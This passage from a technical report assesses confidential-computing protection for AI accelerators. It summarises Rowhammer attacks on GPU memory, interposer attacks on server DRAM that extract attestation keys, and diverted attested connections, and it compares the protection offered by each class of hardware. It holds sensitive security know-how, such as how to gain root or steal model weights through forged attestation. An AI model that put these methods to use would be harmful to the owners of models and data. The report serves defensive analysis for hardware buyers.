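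The next attack targeted page tables instead of weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) again used an A6000 with ECC off, which they say is the default for such cards at two cloud providers. A flipped bit in one of the attacker's own page-table entries can make it point to another page table, which the attacker can then rewrite to reach all of the GPU's memory. The team extracted secret keys from NVIDIA's post-quantum cryptography library and leaked a language model's weights. They also changed a single instruction in NVIDIA's matrix library, which reduced the accuracy of image models to as low as zero.

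The attacks gained access to other programs' GPU memory and root access to the host. Root access is serious on a shared workstation, but the memory access matters more for an accelerator TEE, whose threat model already assumes that the attacker controls the host. Graviton, for instance, keeps its page tables and ownership table in device memory, and a bit flip in either would bypass the command processor's checks.

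### GPUThor and the failure of error correction

The Toronto group disclosed a much stronger attack to NVIDIA in April 2026 and published it in August. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested four workstation cards from NVIDIA's Ampere generation. Earlier attacks mostly opened decoy rows to divert the memory's built-in defence. GPUThor uses a far larger share of its row openings on the rows next to the victim. With ECC off, the team hammered four banks on each card.

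| Card | GDDR6 memory | Flips per GB | Double-bit errors | Triple-bit errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 16 GB | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| RTX A4500 | 20 GB | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 24 GB | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 48 GB | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

GPUHammer had produced 16 flips per GB. The last two columns count the 16-byte pieces of data in which two or three bits flipped. These counts matter most because the ECC on these cards appears to protect each 16-byte piece separately. It corrects one flipped bit and detects two, but it treats three as one and changes the wrong bit without reporting an error.

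The researchers could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which they owned. The other three were rented, and the cloud provider did not offer the option. On the A6000 they caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not repair, at about one an hour, and one silent corruption. Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. They estimate that a cloud server under this attack would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day.

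Detection did not prevent exploitation either. After a double-bit error, the GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop the running program, which could keep using the corrupted data until then. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were in positions suitable for an attack on page tables. Lin and colleagues used such an error to obtain root access on a host with the IOMMU off (the IOMMU limits the host memory a device can reach). Using the silent corruption, they obtained root access even with the IOMMU on. Finding usable bits took about four days, and the attack took under two minutes.

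The result with the IOMMU on depends on one triple-bit error, found in a search of four of the card's 384 banks. Other banks probably contain more, but one example is a poor basis for estimating how many. The detected errors are numerous enough to show that ECC does not reliably stop Rowhammer on this card.

### What NVIDIA now advises

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources among researchers, NVIDIA recommends keeping ECC on, enabling and checking the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing how users share GPUs. It also recommends data-centre products for customers who need higher assurance. OSG adds that operators should not treat ECC as a complete mitigation and that a driver update alone will not fix a hardware problem.

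This is a considerable retreat from the 2025 notice, and most of it is sensible. The advice about the IOMMU fits the evidence if one reads it as a way to limit damage, since an IOMMU would have blocked the attack that used detected errors but not the one that used silent corruption. The IOMMU also protects only the host, so an attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can still read other programs' GPU memory when it is on.

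Monitoring also has gaps. Silent corruption does not trigger the mechanism that retires faulty rows, and the count of corrected errors largely stops rising after a few thousand. Replacing SECDED, the current code, which corrects only single-bit errors, with a stronger one would help but would use more memory and bandwidth.

The advice to buy data-centre products depends on the results for other memory. According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA said the same access patterns caused no bit flips on tested GDDR6X and HBM2e devices. The Toronto group also found none on an A30 with HBM2, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, or several other GDDR6 cards, including the newer Ada generation. But the group had tuned its patterns to the defences in one family of GDDR6 chips, and GPUHammer had found no flips on most cards only a year earlier.

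### Bit flips and HBM

The argument for leaving HBM in plaintext is that its wires are hard to reach. A Rowhammer attack does not need to probe them, because a program with permission to run can have the GPU's own memory controller send the requests through the normal connections. Sealing the package keeps probes out but does not isolate neighboring rows of memory cells from each other.

HBM cells are susceptible to the effect. In *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun and Osseiran (2023) measured bit flips in six HBM2 chips mounted on FPGA boards. Susceptibility varied widely between chips and between the stacked channels inside a chip. They also found an undocumented defence that tracks how often each row is opened. In earlier tests cited in the GPUHammer paper, flipping a bit in HBM2 took around 20,000 activations, compared with a minimum of 12,300 on the A6000.

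A board built for testing memory gives researchers much finer control over the memory chips than a GPU program has. The program also has to get past the caches, the memory controller's merging of requests, and the chip's own defence. None of these studies flipped a bit in HBM from a GPU program, and none measured GDDR7 or HBM3, which the H100 uses. GDDR7 and HBM3 both have error correction inside the memory chips, which hides single flips but can fail when several bits flip together. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA's notice suggests that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may be affected.

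An attack on a confidential GPU would face another obstacle because NVIDIA's confidential mode gives the whole GPU to one CVM, so an attacker renting from the same provider has no memory next to the victim's. Lin and colleagues conclude that this prevents the attack they used against another tenant's model, but they did not test it. None of the cards on which they and their colleagues flipped bits supports confidential mode.

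Two possible attackers remain. The first is a customer of a company that lets its customers run GPU programs inside its CVM. That customer's program could hammer other customers' data, so the company should give each customer a separate GPU if it can. The second is a hostile host, which is a less likely attacker because it cannot run programs on a GPU in confidential mode. However, it can still reach a small unprotected part of the GPU's memory, and these experiments do not show whether requests there could disturb protected rows nearby.

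### What encryption and integrity checks would change

Encrypting memory would not necessarily stop an attacker from ruining a model, and the effect depends on the cipher mode. In counter mode, flipping a bit of ciphertext flips the same bit of plaintext, so the attack on a weight's exponent would work as it does on unencrypted memory.

Other modes encrypt each 16-byte block as a unit, and one flipped bit then turns the whole block into random data. That might do more damage to a model. A block holds eight 16-bit weights. If all eight become random, the chance that at least one of them has a magnitude of 256 or more, or is not a valid number, is

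1 − (23/32)^8 ≈ 93 per cent

because nine of the 32 possible exponents give such a value. Ordinary weights are usually below 1. The attacker would no longer need to hit one particular bit.

Page tables would be much safer under such a mode. The entry for a 2 MB page takes 16 bytes, exactly one block, and a random entry would almost never point where the attacker wanted. Either kind of encryption would also make bits harder to flip. More than half of the flips in the GPUThor tests came from one combination of values in the attacking and victim rows, and an attacker who cannot predict the ciphertext cannot easily arrange those values.

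A MAC on each block would catch nearly all of these changes. The attacker does not know the key, so a corrupted block would have only about a 1 in 2^64 chance of passing an 8-byte check. Counters and a tree would add little here because Rowhammer corrupts data rather than restoring a genuine old copy. The checks must finish before any program uses the data, as GPUThor's 10 milliseconds showed. An attacker could still stop the job by repeatedly making the checks fail.

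### Reading the CPU's memory bus

A company that rents an H100 also depends on the server's CPU, whose memory is usually in replaceable DDR modules. In 2025 three research projects attacked this kind of memory by fitting an interposer between a module and its socket.

*Battering RAM*, by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used a device that cost about $50 and worked on DDR4. The device behaved normally while the server started up and later redirected memory requests to other addresses. This let the researchers read and write memory belonging to SGX enclaves, and load a tampered virtual machine under SEV-SNP that still produced a valid attestation report.

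*WireTap*, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded traffic to DDR4 with equipment costing under $1,000 and recovered the key an SGX server uses to sign its attestation reports. In *TEE.fail*, much the same team recorded traffic to DDR5, the memory that current servers use, for a similar price. They extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, which let them forge reports for both SGX and TDX, and recovered a secret key from software running under SEV-SNP.

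| Attack | Memory | Equipment | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Access to SGX memory; valid reports for tampered SEV-SNP machines |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; a secret key from an SEV-SNP machine |

All three attacks succeeded against memory that the CPU had encrypted. Intel and AMD servers use a cipher that depends only on the key, the address and the data, so writing the same value to the same address twice produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who records the bus can see when a value repeats and, if they know the program, work out secrets from the pattern. A counter for each block would change the ciphertext at every write. The servers also have no integrity tree to detect when an interposer puts back old data. Intel's early SGX had both protections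 but covered only a small region of memory, and Intel dropped them so that later versions could cover much more. Using them to stop these attacks would add the memory traffic that accelerator designers have worked hard to reduce.

### How a broken CPU TEE exposes an intact GPU

The attacks did not target the GPU, but an operator who can read the CVM's session keys from the CPU's memory can still decrypt everything in the bounce buffer.

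An attacker with a stolen attestation key can set up an ordinary virtual machine, which the host can read freely, and sign a report describing it as a genuine CVM. A real H100 attached to that machine passes its own attestation. The company that owns the model checks both reports, finds them valid and releases the key to its weights, and the operator copies the weights before they reach the GPU. *TEE.fail* used forged reports in this way against NVIDIA's confidential computing, to pass off AI workloads as protected when they had no TEE protection.

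An attacker who can get the same weights from a DDR module with a $1,000 device has little reason to attack HBM, which means opening the packages of expensive GPUs and ruining them. Trusting HBM may well be reasonable, but the DDR memory in these servers is easier to attack.

Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks are outside their threat models. Intel said that its memory encryption gives only limited secrecy against someone with physical access and no protection against replay. AMD did not plan a fix. The replies are consistent with what the companies had already published, and customers concerned only about remote intruders or a compromised hypervisor can reasonably accept them. They are inadequate for customers who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator, because the operator has physical access to the servers.

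NVIDIA's stated goals include keeping DDR interposers from leaking data, but the H100 relies on Intel or AMD to protect the DDR, and both companies exclude interposer attacks from their threat models. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's threat model would therefore expect protection that neither NVIDIA nor the CPU vendor provides.

### Connections diverted to another machine

A reputable provider's building security may keep outsiders away from the memory modules, but this helps customers only if they know their data is going to one of that provider's buildings.

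SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Register, describes research on attested TLS led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. TLS encrypts most internet connections, and the attested version adds a report from a TEE so that the client can check which software it is talking to before sending data. Sardar and colleagues found that an attacker can divert a connection meant for a legitimate server to a compromised machine without the client noticing. They examined seven ways of binding the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

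The protocol establishes which software is running but not where. The attacks on memory modules show that genuine TEEs are not all equally safe. If they were, diverting a connection from one to another would do little harm, because the data would still arrive in a protected machine running the approved code. But an attacker could buy a suitable server, fit an interposer in private and divert other people's connections to it. The provider's guards and cameras would not protect those customers, because their data would never reach the provider's machine.

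According to SC Media, the flaw affects systems including Contrast, from the German company Edgeless Systems, and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp. A related vulnerability, CVE-2026-33697, received a high severity rating. A working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification to its work on attested connections. Mathematical proofs should expose faults in a protocol before people deploy it, but they cannot make a report include a location that the hardware does not have.

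A customer could ask the provider for a list of its processors and accept reports only from those. This should stop an attacker from substituting a machine bought elsewhere or using a key stolen from one. It would not help if someone had already extracted a key from a processor on the list. The customer would also have to trust the provider to keep the list accurate, although confidential computing was supposed to reduce reliance on the provider.

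The research concerns the customer's connection to the server. It does not show that an attacker can divert the SPDM session between the CVM and its GPU, which is a separate connection.

### Which assumptions fail

| Evidence | Assumption it contradicts | Assumption it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer and GPUBreach | A GPU program can change only the memory that its page tables allow | One CVM with exclusive use of a GPU is safe from other tenants |
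| GPUThor | ECC makes GDDR6 workstation cards safe from Rowhammer | HBM GPUs resist known access patterns |
| Tests of HBM2 chips | Memory inside a sealed package keeps its contents intact | The wires inside the package are very hard to tap |
| Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail | Encryption protects a CVM's memory from whoever owns the server | CPU TEEs keep out a hostile hypervisor that has no physical access |
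| Diverted connections | A valid report means that the customer has reached the intended machine | An intact TEE protects the data that reaches it |

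## What protection can buyers of consumer, edge and datacentre hardware get?

Few accelerators on sale in late 2026 can keep a model secret from whoever runs the server. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* list for confidential containers has only four GPUs. The H100, H200 and B200 are datacentre GPUs with HBM, and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition is a server card with GDDR7. The list has no workstation or GeForce cards.

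NVIDIA supports a few more GPUs in other set-ups. It describes the B300 as having the mode in its performance tests, and lists Rubin on its product page. The firmware tables in its August 2025 release notes also include the H800 and H20, versions of Hopper for sale in China.

A buyer has to check the rest of the configuration as well as the GPU. In *Hardware (Host) and Platform Software Requirements*, NVIDIA ties support to a validated combination of server model, CPU, GPU, firmware and mode, and warns that "support status changes quickly".

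### Datacentre GPUs with HBM

When paired with a CVM, these GPUs block the host's software from accessing their data, encrypt bulk data on the PCIe link and attest themselves to a remote customer. Their HBM relies on the sealed package for protection against probes.

The mode also needs a suitable CPU. For confidential containers, NVIDIA lists AMD's Milan and Genoa and Intel's Emerald Rapids and Granite Rapids, all server processors. Setting up an Intel host has become easier. In August 2025 it required a modified Linux kernel, but NVIDIA now specifies Ubuntu 25.10's default kernel.

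NVIDIA offers three forms of deployment, and each one trusts different people, as NVIDIA's documentation explains:

- **Confidential virtual machine.** The customer controls the software inside the CVM and does not have to trust the host. This is the arrangement that the example company has used so far.
- **Confidential container.** Each group of containers runs in a protected virtual machine of its own. The customer also has to separate and restrict the software that starts and configures the containers, because an administrator who could order a container to copy out its data would not need to break the hardware.
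- **Confidential Bare Metal.** The customer rents a dedicated server and runs all its software, including the host's. The server's owner is outside the trust boundary, but the customer's own host software and administrators are inside it.

The bare-metal form therefore does not protect an AI developer from its own administrators. An intruder who took over the developer's host software would also be inside the boundary. A developer worried about insiders would do better with a CVM.

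Containers have a different drawback for small customers. The operator must put every GPU in the server into confidential mode and assign them all to one container's virtual machine. The example company needs only one GPU for its 60 GB of weights, so on an eight-GPU server it would have to take seven extra. An ordinary CVM would suit it better, because NVIDIA has supported several CVMs on one Hopper server, each with its own GPU, since August 2025.

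Owning the right GPU may not be enough for commercial use either. NVIDIA's September 2026 licence terms define confidential computing as the company's attestation software used with its datacentre driver and CUDA, and production use has its own licensing requirements.

The bounce buffer was still in use in August 2026. NVIDIA's notes for that month's datacentre driver, *Version 595.91.07(Linux)/596.86(Windows)* (2026), include a workaround for a CUDA timing function in "bounce-buffer CC modes". A year earlier, NVIDIA had listed this function as unsupported in confidential mode.

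### The server card with GDDR7

The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition has the same protection against the host and the same kind of attestation as the datacentre GPUs, and it encrypts the traffic to its DRAM. Its 96 GB of memory could hold the example company's model.

The RTX PRO 6000 would run the model more slowly than a B200. NVIDIA's datasheet, *RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition* (2025), gives the card's memory bandwidth as 1,597 GB/s. Reading 60 GB of weights at that rate takes about 38 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 27 tokens per second. A B200, at 8 TB/s, could reach 133. NVIDIA also supports only one RTX PRO 6000 per CVM, so a model that needs more than 96 GB would not fit.

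This card could be the better choice for keeping data secret from a very well-equipped attacker, because a tap on its memory wiring would yield only ciphertext. A customer who mainly fears tampering has less reason to prefer it to an H100, since the card's wiring is easier to reach and its integrity protection is unconfirmed. With either card, the data also passes through the CPU's memory modules, where interposer attacks have already succeeded.

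A card with "Server Edition" in its name may still lack the confidential mode. The August 2026 driver supports an RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell Server Edition, but NVIDIA's container list does not include it. The driver also supports older server cards from generations without the mode, such as the A100, L4 and L40S.

### Workstation and GeForce cards

NVIDIA documents no confidential mode for any workstation or GeForce card. In the article on its B300 tests, NVIDIA says that the "RTX PRO 6000" has confidential computing in hardware, without specifying whether it means the Workstation, Max-Q Workstation or Server Edition. The release notes and the container list both specify the Server Edition.

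The reason for leaving out the workstation cards is probably product policy. NVIDIA's description of its professional Blackwell cards allows a comparison with the server card:

| | Server Edition | Workstation Edition |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA cores | 24,064 | 24,064 |
| Tensor cores | 752 | 752 |
| Memory | 96 GB GDDR7 | 96 GB GDDR7 |
| Memory connection | 512 bits | 512 bits |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,597 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s |
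| Confidential computing | Supported | No entry |

The Workstation Edition uses NVIDIA's GB202 chip. The Server Edition appears to use it too, since its numbers match and NVIDIA's driver notes refer to datacentre products with this chip. Running the memory at 25 gigabits per second on each connection instead of 28 would account for the difference in bandwidth, so encryption probably isn't the cause.

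If the chips are the same, the workstation card should contain the circuits for encrypting PCIe transfers and DRAM. NVIDIA may have permanently disabled them in the factory, omitted the necessary firmware, or not issued a certificate for the card's device key. It has not said which applies. The buyer cannot fix any of these, since only NVIDIA can sign the firmware or issue the certificate. The datacentre driver's support for the card is no evidence that the mode works, because the same driver runs on workstation cards from several generations.

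The restriction plausibly has a commercial reason. In confidential mode, CUDA programs cannot share data with graphics software such as OpenGL, Vulkan or DirectX, and people buy workstation cards largely for graphics. Also, few workstations would have one of the server processors on NVIDIA's list.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe several hardware features that NVIDIA added to Hopper and Blackwell to make confidential computing mode possible. A software update cannot add them to older cards such as the RTX A6000, the RTX 6000 Ada and GeForce cards of the same age. An external controller could protect the link to such a card but would leave its GDDR in plaintext. On the A6000, the GPUThor attack can also flip bits in that memory from an ordinary GPU program.

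Among GeForce cards, the RTX 5090 may have the necessary circuits because it uses the GB202 chip, while the RTX 3090 and 4090 come from generations without the mode. Anyone who rents a GeForce card from a stranger should assume that the stranger can read the weights and prompts. An owner who controls both the machine and the room can still use such a card safely by relying on the security of the room and the software instead of the card.

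### NVIDIA chips that share memory with the CPU

NVIDIA's small desktop computer, the DGX Spark, combines an Arm CPU and a Blackwell GPU in a single component, the GB10, and the two share LPDDR memory. According to a reply in the forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, the DGX Spark does not support confidential computing. A follow-up answer said this limit is specific to the GB10 and does not apply to every chip that combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU.

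The Jetson AGX Thor, a board for robots and other embedded machines, also has a Blackwell GPU. A more tentative reply in the forum thread *Enabling NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) and TDISP on Jetson AGX Thor* says the board seems not to support confidential computing or TDISP, since both are only for discrete GPUs. Forum replies are weaker evidence than product documents, but these two agree with NVIDIA's list, which includes neither product.

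For GPUs that share the CPU's memory, the obstacle to protection may well be the hardware. An H100 protects a job by putting a firewall around its own memory and copying data in through a bounce buffer. A GPU that uses the CPU's memory has no separate place to copy the data to, so the part of the chip that controls access to the shared memory has to provide the protection.

### How Arm's isolation can protect a phone's GPU or NPU

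Arm processors have two mechanisms for controlling access to shared memory. The older one, TrustZone, divides the system into a normal world, which runs a phone's operating system, and a secure world. An address-space controller checks each request on its way to DRAM and rejects requests from the normal world to secure regions. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA) records which world may use each 4 KB page. The monitor, Arm's most privileged firmware, controls these settings.

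Four research designs extend this isolation to an accelerator. The details come from the survey by Wang and colleagues.

| Design | Accelerator tested | Arm technology | Trusted software that controls access | Accelerator's driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongBox (2022) | Mali-T624 GPU | TrustZone | Monitor | Outside the TEE |
| CAGE (2024) | Mali-T624 GPU | CCA | Monitor and realm manager | Outside the TEE |
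| ASGARD (2025) | NPU of the Rockchip RK3588S | TrustZone | Monitor and secure hypervisor | Inside the TEE |
| Portal (2025) | Mali-G610 GPU | CCA | Monitor and realm manager | Inside the TEE |

StrongBox and CAGE can leave the driver outside because it can manage memory without reading the contents. Suppose a phone app has a private model with 3 billion parameters, which takes up 1.5 GB at four bits each. In outline, a protected job could run like this:

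1. The driver reserves memory for the model and prepares the GPU's page tables.
2. The monitor checks the page tables, then blocks the operating system from the reserved memory and the GPU's registers.
3. Protected software decrypts the weights and the prompt into that memory, and the GPU runs the model.
4. The monitor hands the result to the protected part of the app, wipes the memory and gives the GPU back to the operating system.

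StrongBox and CAGE keep the TCB small, but Wang and colleagues consider them, among other designs, open to malicious firmware in the GPU's microcontroller, the kind of attack that MOLE demonstrated. Portal and ASGARD put the driver in a protected environment, which makes the TCB larger. In ASGARD, a secure hypervisor can use a second layer of address translation to stop the ordinary operating system from reaching the protected memory or the NPU.

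The hardware checks are too coarse to provide all the protection needed. The TrustZone controller protects regions of at least 32 KB and supports only a limited number of them, so a design has to pack its buffers together. CCA can protect any number of 4 KB pages (about 366,000 for the 1.5 GB model), but it cannot make a page read-only. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against relying on firmware alone, and designs also use ordinary page tables for finer permissions.

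CAGE and Portal need a processor with CCA. The Mali-T624 GPU predates CCA by about a decade, and the processors with a Mali-G610 GPU on common development boards also lack it. The researchers presumably emulated CCA, so their designs have been tested less on real hardware than readers might assume from the names of the GPUs.

### Why the shared DRAM stays exposed

Wang and colleagues classify all four designs as having shared memory that an attacker with physical access can read and tamper with. Arm's access checks happen inside the processor, so the memory chip responds to any electrical signals that reach its pins. An adapter under the phone's LPDDR package could therefore record the weights even while the monitor correctly blocks the operating system from accessing the same addresses.

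An encryption engine between the processor's internal wiring and the DRAM would close this gap for secrecy. The CPU and the accelerator use the same memory, so one engine can protect both. Arm has a feature for this, Memory Encryption Contexts, but a given chip may not include it. A buyer should ask whether the engine covers requests from the GPU and NPU as well as the CPU. A buyer should also ask whether it detects altered and replayed data, because the attacks on server memory succeeded against encryption that lacked replay protection.

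None of the four designs is a product that a phone buyer can switch on, but developers have more room to experiment. AvaGPU, another TrustZone design in the survey, ran on NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Orin, the generation before Thor. Wang and colleagues list its shared memory as exposed too. Reusing such work is often difficult because only 12 of the 51 designs in the survey have public source code.

### Thirty-four of 44 accelerators had no attestation

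Wang and colleagues also checked the accelerators on which researchers had built or simulated their designs. Of 44 devices, 34 had no attestation. The researchers had added some form of it themselves to another seven, mostly reprogrammable FPGAs. Only three had attestation from the manufacturer: NVIDIA's H100, Huawei's Ascend 910A and Graphcore's GC200.

Of those three, the H100 is the only one whose attestation this evidence shows in general commercial use. Huawei's attestation is part of GuardAIn, which needed modified firmware, and Graphcore tested ITX on a development board.

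The figure of 34 does not measure the market in 2026. NVIDIA accounts for 18 of the devices without attestation, including a GTX 460 SE from about 2010, but the newer B200 and RTX PRO 6000 are not on the list. Some entries are simulated chips, and a "GTX 2080" and an RTX 2080 are listed separately but are probably the same card. The survey is better evidence that many designs assume a device key that their test hardware did not have. For example, HIX and ASGARD rely on a root of trust in the accelerator, but their test devices, a GTX 580 and a Rockchip NPU respectively, had no attestation.

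A remote customer needs attestation even if the card encrypts both its link and its DRAM. Without attestation, the operator can route the connection to a program that imitates the card. The example company would then agree a key with that program and encrypt its weights with a key the operator holds, and the real card's encryption would never be used.

Attesting the CPU does not verify the device at the other end of the PCIe link. The CPU's report proves that the CVM is genuine and can show that it runs the right driver, but the host still controls which device that driver finds. The device could be an emulator or a genuine card with malicious firmware.

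A local owner can sometimes do without attestation. A company that installs its own machines in shops could put a key into each one before it leaves the workshop, and memory encryption would then help against a thief who opens the case. An accelerator on the same chip as the CPU is also hard to swap for a fake. StrongBox and CAGE can use the CPU's root of trust to check such an accelerator, although its own firmware still needs checking.

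Wang and colleagues point out a privacy risk in having one service check the attestation reports of both the CPU and the GPU. With Intel's TDX and an H100, for example, the CPU maker's service may learn which accelerators a customer uses and how the customer has configured them. They recommend checking the two reports separately or using cryptographic methods that hide these details. For most customers, skipping attestation is a much greater risk.

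### AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Apple

Several large companies make their own accelerators, but there is little evidence about them. AMD plans to build an open-source root of trust, such as Caliptra, into future GPUs, according to Wang and colleagues. That would supply the device key that attestation needs, but not memory encryption or a firewall against the host. The two AMD GPUs in the survey, a Radeon RX Vega 64 and an RX 6900 XT, had no attestation, but both are consumer cards, so this is weak evidence about AMD's datacentre products.

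AMD's SEV-TIO and Intel's TDX Connect do not cover an accelerator's own memory, so buyers cannot infer from either company's confidential CPUs that its accelerators protect the data they hold.

Google rents out H100s in confidential mode, as the benchmark by Wang, Waqas and Smith showed. The survey includes Google's own TPUs only as simulations of the first and third versions, both without attestation. The results of MGX and similar designs on those simulated chips show what researchers think a TPU could do, and are not evidence that a rented TPU has the same protection.

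The survey covers no accelerators from Amazon, Intel or Apple. NVIDIA says that its GPUs will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes Apple Intelligence requests on servers. That does not show whether a Mac or an iPhone can protect a developer's model from the device's owner. Buyers of Amazon, Intel or Apple accelerators should ask for documents that cover device attestation, host access and memory encryption separately, since an assurance about the whole cloud service could leave out any of them.

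### Protection by hardware class

The table applies to buyers who use a supported CVM, turn on confidential mode where it exists and check attestation before sending any data. The memory bus column refers to the accelerator's memory. In the first three rows, an attacker may also be able to reach the data through the CPU's memory.

| Hardware class | Host software attacker | PCIe attacker | Memory-bus attacker | Attestation available |
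|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200, B200 and B300 | Blocked from protected GPU memory | Bulk data encrypted and checked; some control information visible | Relies on the sealed package; HBM in plaintext on Hopper and apparently on Blackwell | Yes |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Blocked, according to NVIDIA | Link encrypted, according to NVIDIA | Encryption of HBM4 unconfirmed | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | Blocked from protected GPU memory | Bulk data encrypted and checked | GDDR7 encrypted; detection of changes and replay unconfirmed | Yes |
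| Older server cards, such as the A100 and L40S | Not blocked | Exposed | HBM protected only by its package; GDDR exposed | None for confidential mode |
| Workstation cards | Not blocked | Exposed | No documented protection | None documented for confidential mode |
| GeForce cards | Not blocked | Exposed | No documented protection | None documented for confidential mode |
| DGX Spark and Jetson Thor | No NVIDIA confidential mode, according to forum replies | Does not apply to the built-in GPU | No documented protection | None documented for confidential mode |
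| Phones and boards with a design like StrongBox, CAGE, ASGARD or Portal | Blocked by Arm's isolation | Does not apply to a built-in accelerator | Exposed unless the platform encrypts its DRAM | Possible through the CPU's root of trust |
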